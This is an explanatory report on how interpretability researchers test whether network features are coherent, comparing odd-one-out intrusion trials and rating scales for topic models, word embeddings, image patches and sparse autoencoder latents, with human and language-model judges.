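# How task format, distractors, exemplars and context change human judgments of network features

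## Network features and the parts of a coherence test

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, and much of it assigns meanings to their parts. A researcher finds a unit that responds strongly to some inputs, looks through them, and decides that the unit detects dogs, or legal language, or the colour red. A coherence test checks such a decision by showing a judge inputs that make the unit respond. The judge might have to spot an input that does not belong, or do some other task that is easy if the inputs share a recognisable property and hard if they do not. Coherence is the degree to which the judge can see one common property.

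The method predates today's language models. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a large text collection into themes. They took five words that a program had grouped together, mixed in a sixth from elsewhere and asked people to find it. They observed that most people readily pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" but can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

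### Features and their activations

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A feature is a neuron, a channel or a learned direction in the network, and researchers can measure its activation on an input. A neuron is one position in the list. A channel, in a network that processes images, is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all of a layer's neurons, and its activation rises with the weighted sum of the layer's numbers.

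Researchers can record activations without special equipment because the network is a program. They run the input and store the layer's numbers, and they can do this for every neuron at once, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has one activation per token. A sentence counts as activating the feature when at least one of its tokens does. To find such sentences, researchers run a large body of text through the network. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens in blocks of 256 and then worked with excerpts of 32 tokens.

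Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on two or more unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). A suspected cause is superposition. In superposition, a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own direction, and many directions share the same neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still introduces superposition as a hypothesised cause.

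If the conjecture holds, the meaningful units are directions, and somebody has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the autoencoder approximates the layer's list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ as

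$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th learned direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of direction $i$ in this input. Each learned direction is a latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Many papers call latents simply "features". They are features, but so are neurons, and a score for one kind need not resemble a score for the other. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 latents.

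### Why a latent is nearly always at zero

The autoencoder computes each activation as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent whose weighted sum is negative has an activation of exactly zero. The training objective penalises both poor reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$ and the total amount of activation, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few latents and most activations are zero. Other designs fix the number of active latents. The autoencoders trained in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) keep the 32 largest activations and set the rest to zero.

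The resulting activations are very sparse. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses autoencoders with 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active on an average token, so the average latent is at zero on roughly 99.9% of tokens. A sentence picked at random will almost never activate the latent under study, so inactive test inputs are easy to find and active ones are scarce. Paulo and colleagues found that, in one autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, 15% of the latents in an average layer never activated anywhere in their 10 million tokens, so a judge has no active examples of them to look at.

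A latent activates more strongly on some inputs than on others, and the content of the inputs often varies with the strength. For an Arabic-script latent studied by Bricken and colleagues, 98% of the tokens that activated it above a value of 5 were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those that barely activated it. To track this variation, researchers rank a feature's activating inputs from weakest to strongest and divide the ranking into ten equal groups, called activation deciles. For their own scoring, Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. If strong activations are rare, the top interval holds far fewer inputs than the top decile would, so two studies that both report on "the strongest activations" may have shown their judges quite different material.

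### The parts of a trial

Suppose a network feature, here a latent, activates on sentences about citrus fruit. Researchers have recorded several hundred of these sentences, including "She squeezed a lemon over the fish" and "The oranges came by rail in wooden crates". To test whether people can see the pattern, a researcher has to assemble a trial, and its parts are much the same whatever form the trial takes.

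The citrus feature is the target feature. The lemon and orange sentences are exemplars, inputs that activate the feature and that the judge sees as instances of it. Most trials also contain a distractor, an input that activates the feature much less or not at all. Researchers draw a random distractor without regard to its similarity to the exemplars, for example "The company may deduct the loss from its taxable income". They choose a near distractor because it resembles the exemplars in meaning or appearance, for example "The apples from the lower field went to the cider press". A judge who has understood only that the exemplars concern fruit will reject the tax sentence as confidently as one who has understood that they concern citrus, but will have trouble with the apple sentence.

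The display is how the inputs are shown to the judge, including their number, their length and any marks on them. Paulo and Belrose highlight the tokens that activate the feature. No token in the distractor activates it, so they highlight about as many random tokens there. Otherwise, the judge could identify the distractor by its lack of highlights, whatever its content.

The next part is the question, which tells the judge what to answer. It comes with a chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing. For a choice among $n$ items, exactly one of which is right, the chance level is $1/n$: about 17% for the six words of Chang and colleagues, 20% for five sentences, and 50% for two. Accuracy should be compared with this level, since 50% correct is no better than guessing between two sentences but a strong result among five. The number of trials also matters. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability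 of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a network that predicts protein structures, a language model judged trials of five items, and a latent counted as interpretable at 50% correct. Even for the latents with the fewest trials, 24, guessing would score that high at most about once in a thousand attempts.

The score, finally, condenses many answers into one number for the feature. Chang and colleagues used the plainest version, which they call model precision:

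$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}=\omega_k\right)$$

$S$ is the number of people, $\omega_k$ is the out-of-place word in the set for topic $k$, and $i_{k,s}$ is the word person $s$ picked, so the formula gives the fraction of people who found the out-of-place word. Paulo and Belrose also score a latent by the judge's accuracy, but they take all the exemplars in a trial from one decile and average over the ten deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

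### Four formats

In odd-one-out intrusion, the judge sees several exemplars mixed with one distractor, called the intruder, and must pick the item that does not belong. For example, the judge might see four sentences about citrus and one about tax.

In a coherence rating, the judge sees the citrus sentences without an intruder and grades, on a fixed scale, how clearly they share one property.

In explanation matching, the judge sees an input and an explanation, which is a short written description of what activates the feature (here "sentences about citrus fruit"). The judge says whether the description fits the input, and the researcher compares the judge's answers with the recorded activations.

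The fourth format is the prediction of held-out activations. The judge sees exemplars, then one or more inputs that are not among them, for example a new sentence about grapefruit next to the one about apples. The judge predicts which of these inputs activates the feature. If there are two inputs to choose from, the trial is a two-alternative forced choice.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used photographs in this last format, which has a chance level of 50%. A rating has no right answer and therefore no chance level, so the researcher has to decide what a grade of 3 means. In explanation matching, the chance level depends on the mix of inputs. Paulo and colleagues score each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so a judge who answers at random gets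 half of them right, and so does one who always answers "yes". On a natural sample of text, where a typical latent is at zero more than 99% of the time, a judge could be almost perfectly accurate by always answering "no". Explanation matching scores also depend on the wording of the description, which is not a property of the feature. Paulo and Belrose object to the format because a feature may be easy to recognise but hard to put into words, so a bad sentence can lower the score of a good feature.

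### Why researchers ask people, and why models often answer

Topic models and sparse autoencoders learn without supervision, so there is no list of correct themes to check their results against. Chang and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to human judgments. They also found that the obvious substitute, measuring how well a topic model predicts unseen text, is misleading, because models that predicted better often had topics that made less sense to readers. Bricken and colleagues looked for a statistic that would show whether an autoencoder was working. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked, so they relied partly on inspection by eye. They write that they have no metric "we trust more than human judgment of interpretability".

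Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a human can intuitively understand its meaning and use that understanding to tell activating inputs from others. On that definition, a human test measures interpretability directly, and every other test is a proxy. But a network may rely on properties that people cannot perceive, a worry that Borowski and colleagues raise about image networks. A feature that tracks such a property would fail every human test even though the network uses it. A low score therefore shows that judges did not see a pattern in what they were shown, but not that there is none.

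Human raters are slow and expensive, however, and there are now too many features for them to rate. One set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 425,984 latents, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's later collection, covers three sites in every layer of models in five sizes. By comparison, the single annotator in the study by Bricken and colleagues scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, and they call the work labour-intensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one explanation of one neuron against every image in a dataset, with three paid raters, would cost about $600. They cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by selecting the images that matter most and combining noisy answers better.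 Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring explanations for 100,000 latents with an open language model, on 100 texts each, at roughly $600 to $700. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference in cost is too large for better human rating methods to close.

Researchers often use a language model as the judge and justify this by having people repeat a small part of the work. In *C2R* (2026), three annotators repeated a model's activation predictions for 30 latents. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that, on 150 texts, a model agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses two annotators and 40 features. Samples of this size can reveal that a model is badly wrong, but they are too small to show whether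 it errs on particular kinds of feature. Agreement in one format or with one display also does not guarantee agreement in another. The choice of model matters too. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.64 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

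## Finding the odd one out

In an intrusion trial, the judge picks the item that does not belong, without having to say what the others have in common. The task is easy to score because the researcher planted the intruder and so knows the right answer. Scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how the researcher chose the intruder, who answered, and how the researcher combined the answers.

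### Words from a topic

A topic model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability under each topic. To build a trial, Chang and colleagues picked a topic at random and took its five most probable words. They added a sixth word, the intruder, which had to be improbable in that topic, or it might fit the same theme and leave the trial with no right answer. It also had to be probable in some other topic. Otherwise many intruders would be rare words, which people could pick out for looking unusual without considering what the other five had in common. The researchers then shuffled the six words.

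They ran the task on three kinds of topic model, each fitted with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They first removed proper nouns, which had required too much encyclopedic knowledge in early experiments. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for a fee, answered each trial. The instructions told them to attend to the meanings of the words and to ignore spelling and grammatical use. This works for themes, but it would hide the pattern in a feature that responds to a word ending or a punctuation mark.

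With eight judges, model precision (the fraction who pick the true intruder) can only change in steps of one eighth, and guessing gives one sixth on average. One topic from the newspaper articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis", which the topic model had included in the topic, so at most one judge found the planted word and precision was at most 0.125. Yet the judges clearly saw politics in the other four words. A topic with no theme could have scored just as low, but its judges would have spread their choices across the words. Recording which wrong item people choose, as well as how often they are wrong, would help distinguish the two cases.

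Chang and colleagues compared these scores with held-out likelihood, the usual measure of how well a topic model predicts unseen text. They fitted each model to 80% of the documents and computed the probability it gave to the words in the rest. The correlated topic model, which allows for themes that tend to appear together, usually had the highest likelihood. With 100 topics on the newspaper articles, its average log likelihood was −7.265, against −7.276 for latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard model (values nearer zero are better). But its topics did worst with the human judges, and precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

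Part of that gap may come from the trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model's topics are correlated, the intruder may be a probable word from a closely related topic. People then miss it because it fits, and the topic gets a low score even though its own words go together. Words with several meanings also seem to have made trials harder, since precision correlated at −0.235 with the number of dictionary senses of the displayed words.

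Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, repeated the task with newer topic models. They calculated that telling two models apart reliably takes at least fifteen judges per topic. Average precision was between 0.7 and 0.8, close to the roughly 0.8 that Chang and colleagues had found for latent Dirichlet allocation. Judges reported knowing the words more than 90% of the time for two of the models, but only 70% of the time for a neural model with narrower, more esoteric topics. Precision on that model's topics rose substantially once the researchers dropped answers from judges who said they did not know the words.

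Judges sometimes missed the intruder even when they knew all the words. One topic consisted of "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of judges found its intruder, hardly better than guessing. The words come from the property listings in the *New York Times*, and a person who has those listings in mind sees the connection easily. A low intrusion score can therefore mean that the judges lacked the background to see a pattern that other readers would recognize.

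### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Researchers can rank the whole vocabulary by any one position in the list, called a dimension, and use the top words as they would use the top words of a topic. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used this method in *SPINE* to test an early sparse autoencoder. They trained it on two standard sets of 300-dimensional embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, to rewrite every word with a few active dimensions out of 1,000. Those 1,000 dimensions are called latents in this report.

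Each trial showed a dimension's top four words and an intruder, so chance accuracy was 20%. The intruder ranked in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of at least one other, a rule taken from Chang and colleagues. The researchers tested 300 dimensions from each of six sets of vectors: the original GloVe and word2vec embeddings, and two sparse versions of each, one made with their own method (SPINE) and one with an older method (SPOWV). Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one of the three answers at random if all the workers disagreed.

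| Vectors | Intruder found, by majority vote | At least two workers agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 22.97% | 76% | 22% |
| GloVe, SPOWV | 28.18% | 74% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.35% | 83% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26.08% | 77% | 18% |
| word2vec, SPOWV | 41.75% | 79% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.83% | 91% | 48% |

If three people guessed at random among five words, all three would agree 4% of the time, and at least two would agree 52% of the time. The agreement columns show that workers agreed far more often than that on the original GloVe vectors, yet their majority answer was the intruder only 23% of the time, so they were often agreeing on the wrong word. Perhaps one of the top four words stood out for some other reason, as "taxis" did, or perhaps some workers had habits such as clicking the same position in every list.

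Majority voting also moves above-chance scores further from chance. If each worker independently finds the intruder 60% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other four words, the majority vote finds it 72% of the time. If workers guess, the vote is still right only 20% of the time. A majority-vote score of 68% therefore corresponds to a lower model precision, which averages over individual judges. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between SPINE and the original embeddings.

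SPINE's performance also depends on the test. The 2024 study *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* tested it on French words, with three or four people per trial, who gave each word one of three answers. Success rates were low for both SPINE and the method it was compared with. The words, the judges and the answer format all differed from the original test, so we can't tell which of them made the task harder.

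### Patches of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) adapted the task to images in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, cuts photographs of one kind of object, such as police vans, into patches at three sizes, runs each patch through an image classifier, and groups patches with similar activations in one layer. A group might contain tyres or pieces of asphalt. Because each group is a cluster of similar activations rather than a single neuron or direction, the test gives better evidence about the layer as a whole than about any one feature in it.

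Thirty people saw six images at a time and picked the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about groups that ACE had found and 15 about concepts that humans had labelled. They were right on 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Scores this high can't distinguish a better method from a slightly worse one, because both will end up near 100%. ACE also tidies each cluster before anyone sees it, keeping only the 40 patches nearest the centre. This didn't guarantee that patches the network represents similarly would look alike to people, but in these groups they clearly did. The result applies only to the core of each cluster, so it doesn't measure what share of an image network's features people can understand.

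### Sentences that activate a latent

For language models, Paulo and Belrose replaced single words with excerpts of text, because many latents activate on several tokens in the same passage. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and tested 56 latents, about 14 from each layer. For each trial, they chose one of the latent's activation deciles at random and drew four exemplars from it, each 32 tokens long. The intruder was a passage that activates another latent but not the one being tested. Like Chang's rule, this keeps the intruder from standing out as noise. With five passages per trial, random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

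Human accuracy averaged 65%, and 78% when the exemplars came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose judged the trials themselves. They did not know which decile they were looking at, and they mixed the latents so that trials on the same one seldom followed each other. A task with a right answer also leaves less room for wishful thinking than a request for an opinion. But they knew how they had built the trials and had spent a lot of time looking at latents, so their 65% is probably closer to what specialists would score than to what ordinary readers would. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used outside judges, recruiting 42 paid participants through Prolific. They had to pass a screening test, then find the example that did not belong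 in sets of four highlighted texts.

The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 also answered 50 trials on each of the same 56 latents. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.85. Rank correlation compares only the order of the latents, so it can be high even if one judge is consistently better, and humans did score higher than the model on most latents. Paulo and Belrose find the human advantage encouraging because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. Memory may explain part of the gap, since a person who has seen a latent several times can remember what it responded to, whereas the model had no memory of earlier trials. Mixing the order of the trials reduces this effect but cannot remove it.

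The individual scores are rough because a person answered only 10 to 20 trials on a typical latent. At 15 trials, the score for a latent whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. To check whether people agree with each other, two human judges scored 40 latents with only three to five trials each. Their scores correlated at 0.87, but one different answer moves a latent's score by 20 to 33 points. On the same set, the model's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge and at only 0.69 with the other. This is a reason for caution about the 0.85, because the model's apparent match to humans depends on which person it is compared with.

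Paulo and Belrose published a later version at the ICLR conference in 2026, with 105 latents instead of 56. In this version, mean human accuracy was 64% and the rank correlation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 0.83, so the main results held up when the sample nearly doubled. However, the correlation with the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The caption of the results table still gives 56 latents, though the text gives 105. The authors were again the human judges. The new version also applies the task to autoencoders for other models, including Gemma 2 9B, but only language models judged those.

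Two changes of wording matter more than the numbers. In the earlier version, a latent at or below 20% was "clearly uninterpretable"; in the later one, it is probably uninterpretable "just by looking at activating contexts". The earlier definition of interpretability also required that a human intuitively understand the latent's meaning, while the later one requires only that a human can tell activating texts from others. The new definition fits the task better, since an intrusion trial records whether the judge chose correctly, not what the judge understood.

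### What a correct answer shows

One correct answer shows very little, because a judge who guesses is right one time in five. Luck still matters a good deal over ten trials, because a judge who sees no pattern will get four or more right about one time in eight. Accuracy well above chance over many trials establishes that the judge can tell the latent's exemplars from texts that activate other latents.

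The accuracy threshold above chance is a choice. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, where a language model was the judge, 61 of the 141 latents passed a statistical test for accuracy above 20%. The researchers instead based every result on a 50% threshold, which they call deliberately conservative.

A judge can find the intruder by using any property that the exemplars share and the intruder lacks, so above-chance accuracy does not show which property the judge used. For the citrus latent, a judge who noticed only that the exemplars are about food would still score 100% against intruders about tax.

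Ghorbani and colleagues found evidence that people form different ideas of the same group. In a second experiment, they showed 30 people four patches from one ACE group next to four random patches from the same kind of photograph. People chose the real group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe it in one word, only 56% of people on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Either description would let a judge reject a picture of a wheel, but only the first would fit a picture of a hand.

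The judge never has to name the property, so the task avoids Paulo and Belrose's objection to written explanations, but it gives the researcher only a score and no description. *Word Equations* (2020) studied sparse word embeddings in which each dimension has a word as its label, and ran the intrusion task with and without that label as a hint. People found the intruder significantly more often with the hint (p = 0.040), so some of their failures without it must have come from missing a property that the exemplars shared. A low intrusion score alone can't distinguish these failures from cases where the exemplars share nothing.

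The trial also doesn't test inputs the judge never sees, or what the network does with the feature. Topic models have shown a similar gap. In Chang and colleagues' second task, topic intrusion, the judge reads the opening of a document and sees four topics. Three are the topics the model assigned most strongly to the document, and the judge must find the other one. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, used this task on a deliberately crude model that put words with similar embeddings into the same topic, such as "river, creek, lake, rivers, dam". Of the five models they compared, this one had the most coherent topics by an automatic measure of how often a topic's words occur together. Yet people found the intruding topic only 39% of the time for news articles and 48% for a collection of British texts, against 84% and 66% for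 latent Dirichlet allocation, where guessing gives 25%. The crude model's topics were coherent but described the documents badly. A latent could fail in the same way if anyone would group its exemplars together but its role in the network has little to do with what they share.

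## Rating coherence on a scale

A researcher can also drop the intruder and ask the judge to grade how well the exemplars go together. A grade can reflect a partial pattern that an intrusion trial can hide. The topic that mixed "taxis" with four words about politics scored close to zero on intrusion, but a judge could give the same five words a middling grade.

### Three grades for a topic

Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, asked nine people to grade 237 topics from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). They drew the topics at random from two topic models, one with 200 topics from 55,000 news articles and one with 400 topics from 12,000 books, and showed each topic as its ten most probable words. They gave the judges guidelines with examples of good and bad topics, and told them to consider whether a topic was coherent, meaningful and easy to label,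 and whether it resembled a subject heading. The practical test was whether a judge could imagine using the topic in a search interface to find documents about a particular subject.

All nine judges gave a 3 to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and a 1 to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key". The second list may contain two themes, since "bond", "bill", "rate" and "treas" suggest the government debt market and most of the other words are names. If so, it resembles a polysemantic feature, and the judges gave it the lowest grade because it has no single subject. Newman and colleagues note that the topics judged useless are stable statistical patterns in the texts, so a grade of 1 does not mean the words were grouped by chance.

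The search test also lowers the ratings of patterns that people can recognise but would never look up. For example, every rater gave a 1 to the book topic "soon, short, longer, carried, rest, turned, raised, filled, turn, allowed", which reads like ordinary storytelling vocabulary. Language models have many features of this kind. In one of their larger autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. A reader can easily spot "the" in mathematical prose but would have little reason to search for it.

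Newman and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the rank correlation between each judge's grades and the median grade of the other eight, then averaging the nine correlations. The average was 0.79 for the news topics and 0.82 for the book topics. These figures are probably higher than the agreement between any two judges would be, because the median smooths out individual oddities. Newman and colleagues treated them as the upper limit for an automatic measure. A statistic of how often a topic's words occur close together in Wikipedia came near that limit, at 0.78 for news and 0.74 for books. Topic modellers later came to rely on automatic measures of this type. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models and found none with a systematic human evaluation.

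### A rubric with several items

Readers can't tell from a single grade what the judge was grading. Bricken and colleagues split their grade into parts, one of which covers the feature's effect on the network's output and has no counterpart for topics. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A feature raises some of these scores, and the tokens whose scores it raises should make sense given what activates the feature.

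| Step | What the annotator does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form an interpretation from the activations in all intervals and the tokens whose logits the feature raises | none |
| 2 | Rate confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| 3 | Rate how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| 4 | Rate how well the raised tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| 5 | If some raised tokens do not fit, check whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
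| 6 | Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because a perfect score on step 4 leaves nothing to check in step 5. A feature can therefore reach 14 if all its raised tokens fit, or if a few don't fit but differ clearly in strength from the rest.

The total adds up different qualities, so very different features can have the same total. A feature with 3 points for confidence, 5 for its activating tokens and none for its outputs or specificity scores 8, as does a feature with 2 points on each of the four items. Bricken and colleagues considered features quite interpretable above 8, a cutoff they call very subjective.

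A blinded annotator scored activation intervals from latents and neurons, each in light of the unit's overall interpretation. The median for latent intervals was 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. No reasonable change to the cut-off of 8 would reverse that result. However, the annotator was one of the researchers and had helped write the rubric, and no second person scored the same material. A more lenient judge might have found some hypothesis for many of the neurons and narrowed the gap. The sample also covered only two or three of the average unit's 11 intervals, though Bricken and colleagues found that intervals of stronger activation fitted the interpretations better.

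### Five-point scales in 2026

Recent studies more often use a single scale from 1 to 5, and the judge is often a language model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used such a scale to test whether an autoencoder's latents become harder to understand when, to save storage, each latent's direction uses only a few of the layer's 512 numbers.

He took 25 latents from each of three autoencoders and made a one-page dashboard for each latent, showing the 15 passages of 16 tokens on which it activated most strongly, with the activating token highlighted. Code numbers hid which autoencoder a latent came from. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, graded every dashboard from 1 (unrelated activations) to 5 (a clear unifying theme), and no people took part. The models also proposed a label of one to three words or answered "no clear concept".

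| Autoencoder | Mean grade | 95% interval | Latents with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 3.21–3.96 | 100% |
| 200 numbers per latent | 3.72 | 3.34–4.06 | 96% |
| 7 numbers per latent | 2.83 | 2.43–3.27 | 84% |

The most compressed autoencoder clearly scored worse than the other two, which were too close to separate. With 25 latents per autoencoder, the test would probably have missed any difference smaller than about half a point. Latents received a named concept more often than a high grade. In the bottom row, most were named even though the average grade is below the middle of the scale.

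Each model graded each dashboard three times at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little. Agreement between the two models is a better check, and their grades had a rank correlation of 0.74. All the passages came from the top of the activation range, so the grades describe the latents' strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues had sampled the whole range because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a judge sees only the top examples.

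In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders independently graded written interpretations of 40 latents. They used five-point scales for how well each interpretation fitted the latent's inputs, how well it fitted the outputs, and how plausibly it explained the link between them. Their plausibility grades had a rank correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 latents.

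These figures show that two specialists can use a five-point scale consistently. They are weaker evidence about the coherence of exemplars, because the researchers were grading written explanations of latents. The choice of latents probably also raised the correlation between the two raters, since the sample deliberately spanned low, middle and high scores from the study's automatic judge, and raters correlate more easily when scores are widely spread. In the full set of 250 latents, at least 80% ended with an automatic score of 4 or 5, so a random sample would have been bunched at the top, where small disagreements change the order more. The two researchers also labeled each latent's input and output meanings as the same, different but connected, or unconnected. They agreed on only 70% of these labels, so similar grades did not always come from the same understanding of the latent.

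### What a judge compares the exemplars with

Suppose two judges rate the citrus feature from the sentences about lemons and oranges. One thinks "citrus fruit" and the other thinks "food". Both see a property that every sentence shares, so both give a 5. A different feature that activates on food of every kind, with exemplars that mention bread, soup and lemons, also deserves a 5. The two features have the same rating even though only the second activates on a sentence about bread.

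An intrusion trial with a near distractor, such as the sentence about apples, would distinguish between the two judges. A rating has no distractors, so the judge sees nothing that favours the narrower reading. Bricken and colleagues' specificity item partly makes up for this, but it accounts for only 3 of the 14 points. If "food" loses two of those points and is otherwise perfect, the feature scores 12, the same as the median latent interval in their study.

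Without a distractor, a judge can also give credit for properties that the exemplars share with almost everything else. For example, sentences from a newspaper archive all sound like news. In an intrusion trial, the intruder comes from the same archive and also sounds like news, so the shared style doesn't help identify it. A person who rates the sentences without an intruder has to remember what ordinary sentences from that archive are like and discount the style they share.

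The lack of a chance level also makes average grades hard to interpret. Someone who picked grades at random on a five-point scale would average 3, which is above the 2.83 that Mendoza-Smith reports for the most compressed autoencoder. His two judges were clearly not guessing, since their grades correlated at 0.74. But we can't tell from the 2.83 average how far those latents are from having no pattern at all. One way to find out would be to mix in dashboards of randomly drawn passages and see how the judges grade them. The neurons partly served this purpose for Bricken and colleagues, since the same annotator gave them a median score of 0, which shows that points were not easy to get under the rubric.

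### Strict and lenient judges

Since there is no right answer, each judge also decides how strict to be. Suppose one judge grades three features 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient judge grades them 3, 4 and 5. Their rank correlation is 1, and their grades for each feature differ by only one point. But if a feature needs at least a 4 to count as interpretable, the first judge passes one feature and the second passes two.

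*From Input to Output* also reports a statistic that picks up this kind of difference, quadratic-weighted kappa. For grades $a_i$ and $b_i$ that two judges give to feature $i$, it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(a_i-b_i)^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,(a_i-b_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two judges' grades for the same feature. The denominator is the same average over all pairings of one judge's grades with the other's, which is the disagreement we would expect if the grades were unrelated to the features. In the example, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 21/9, so kappa is only 0.57. The two researchers in the study reached 0.841 on plausibility, so they ordered the features similarly and were about equally strict.

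Written descriptions of each grade, often called anchors, are meant to make judges equally strict, but they don't always work. In *From Input to Output*, two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, applied the same anchors to the same evidence. Their grades for the link between inputs and outputs had a rank correlation of 0.649 and differed by about half a point on average. Unclear anchors may be part of the reason. Grade 1 is for a relation with no support and grade 2 is for one that the evidence contradicts, although many people would consider a contradicted relation worse.

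The endpoints of a scale matter too. In *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a version of Newman and colleagues' question. Their prompt asked for a grade on a "3-point scale", but described 3 as "meaningful and highly coherent" and 0 as "useless", which allows four grades. One standard topic model averaged 1.3 over 20 topics. That is a little below the middle of a scale from 0 to 3, but close to the bottom of Newman and colleagues' scale from 1 to 3. Another model averaged 0.7, which is below the older scale's minimum.

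### What ratings do well

A rater can place a feature between clear and meaningless with a single grade, while an intrusion trial gives only a right or wrong answer, so researchers need many trials before the fraction of right answers means much. Grades are also uncertain, but with the same effort a researcher can ask several people to grade the same feature and learn how much their standards differ.

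Ratings also let judges record doubt. A person who sees no pattern in an intrusion trial still has to choose a sentence, but in the Bricken rubric they can give a 0, and Mendoza-Smith's models could answer "no clear concept". The confidence item also separates a firm interpretation from a tentative one that fits equally well.

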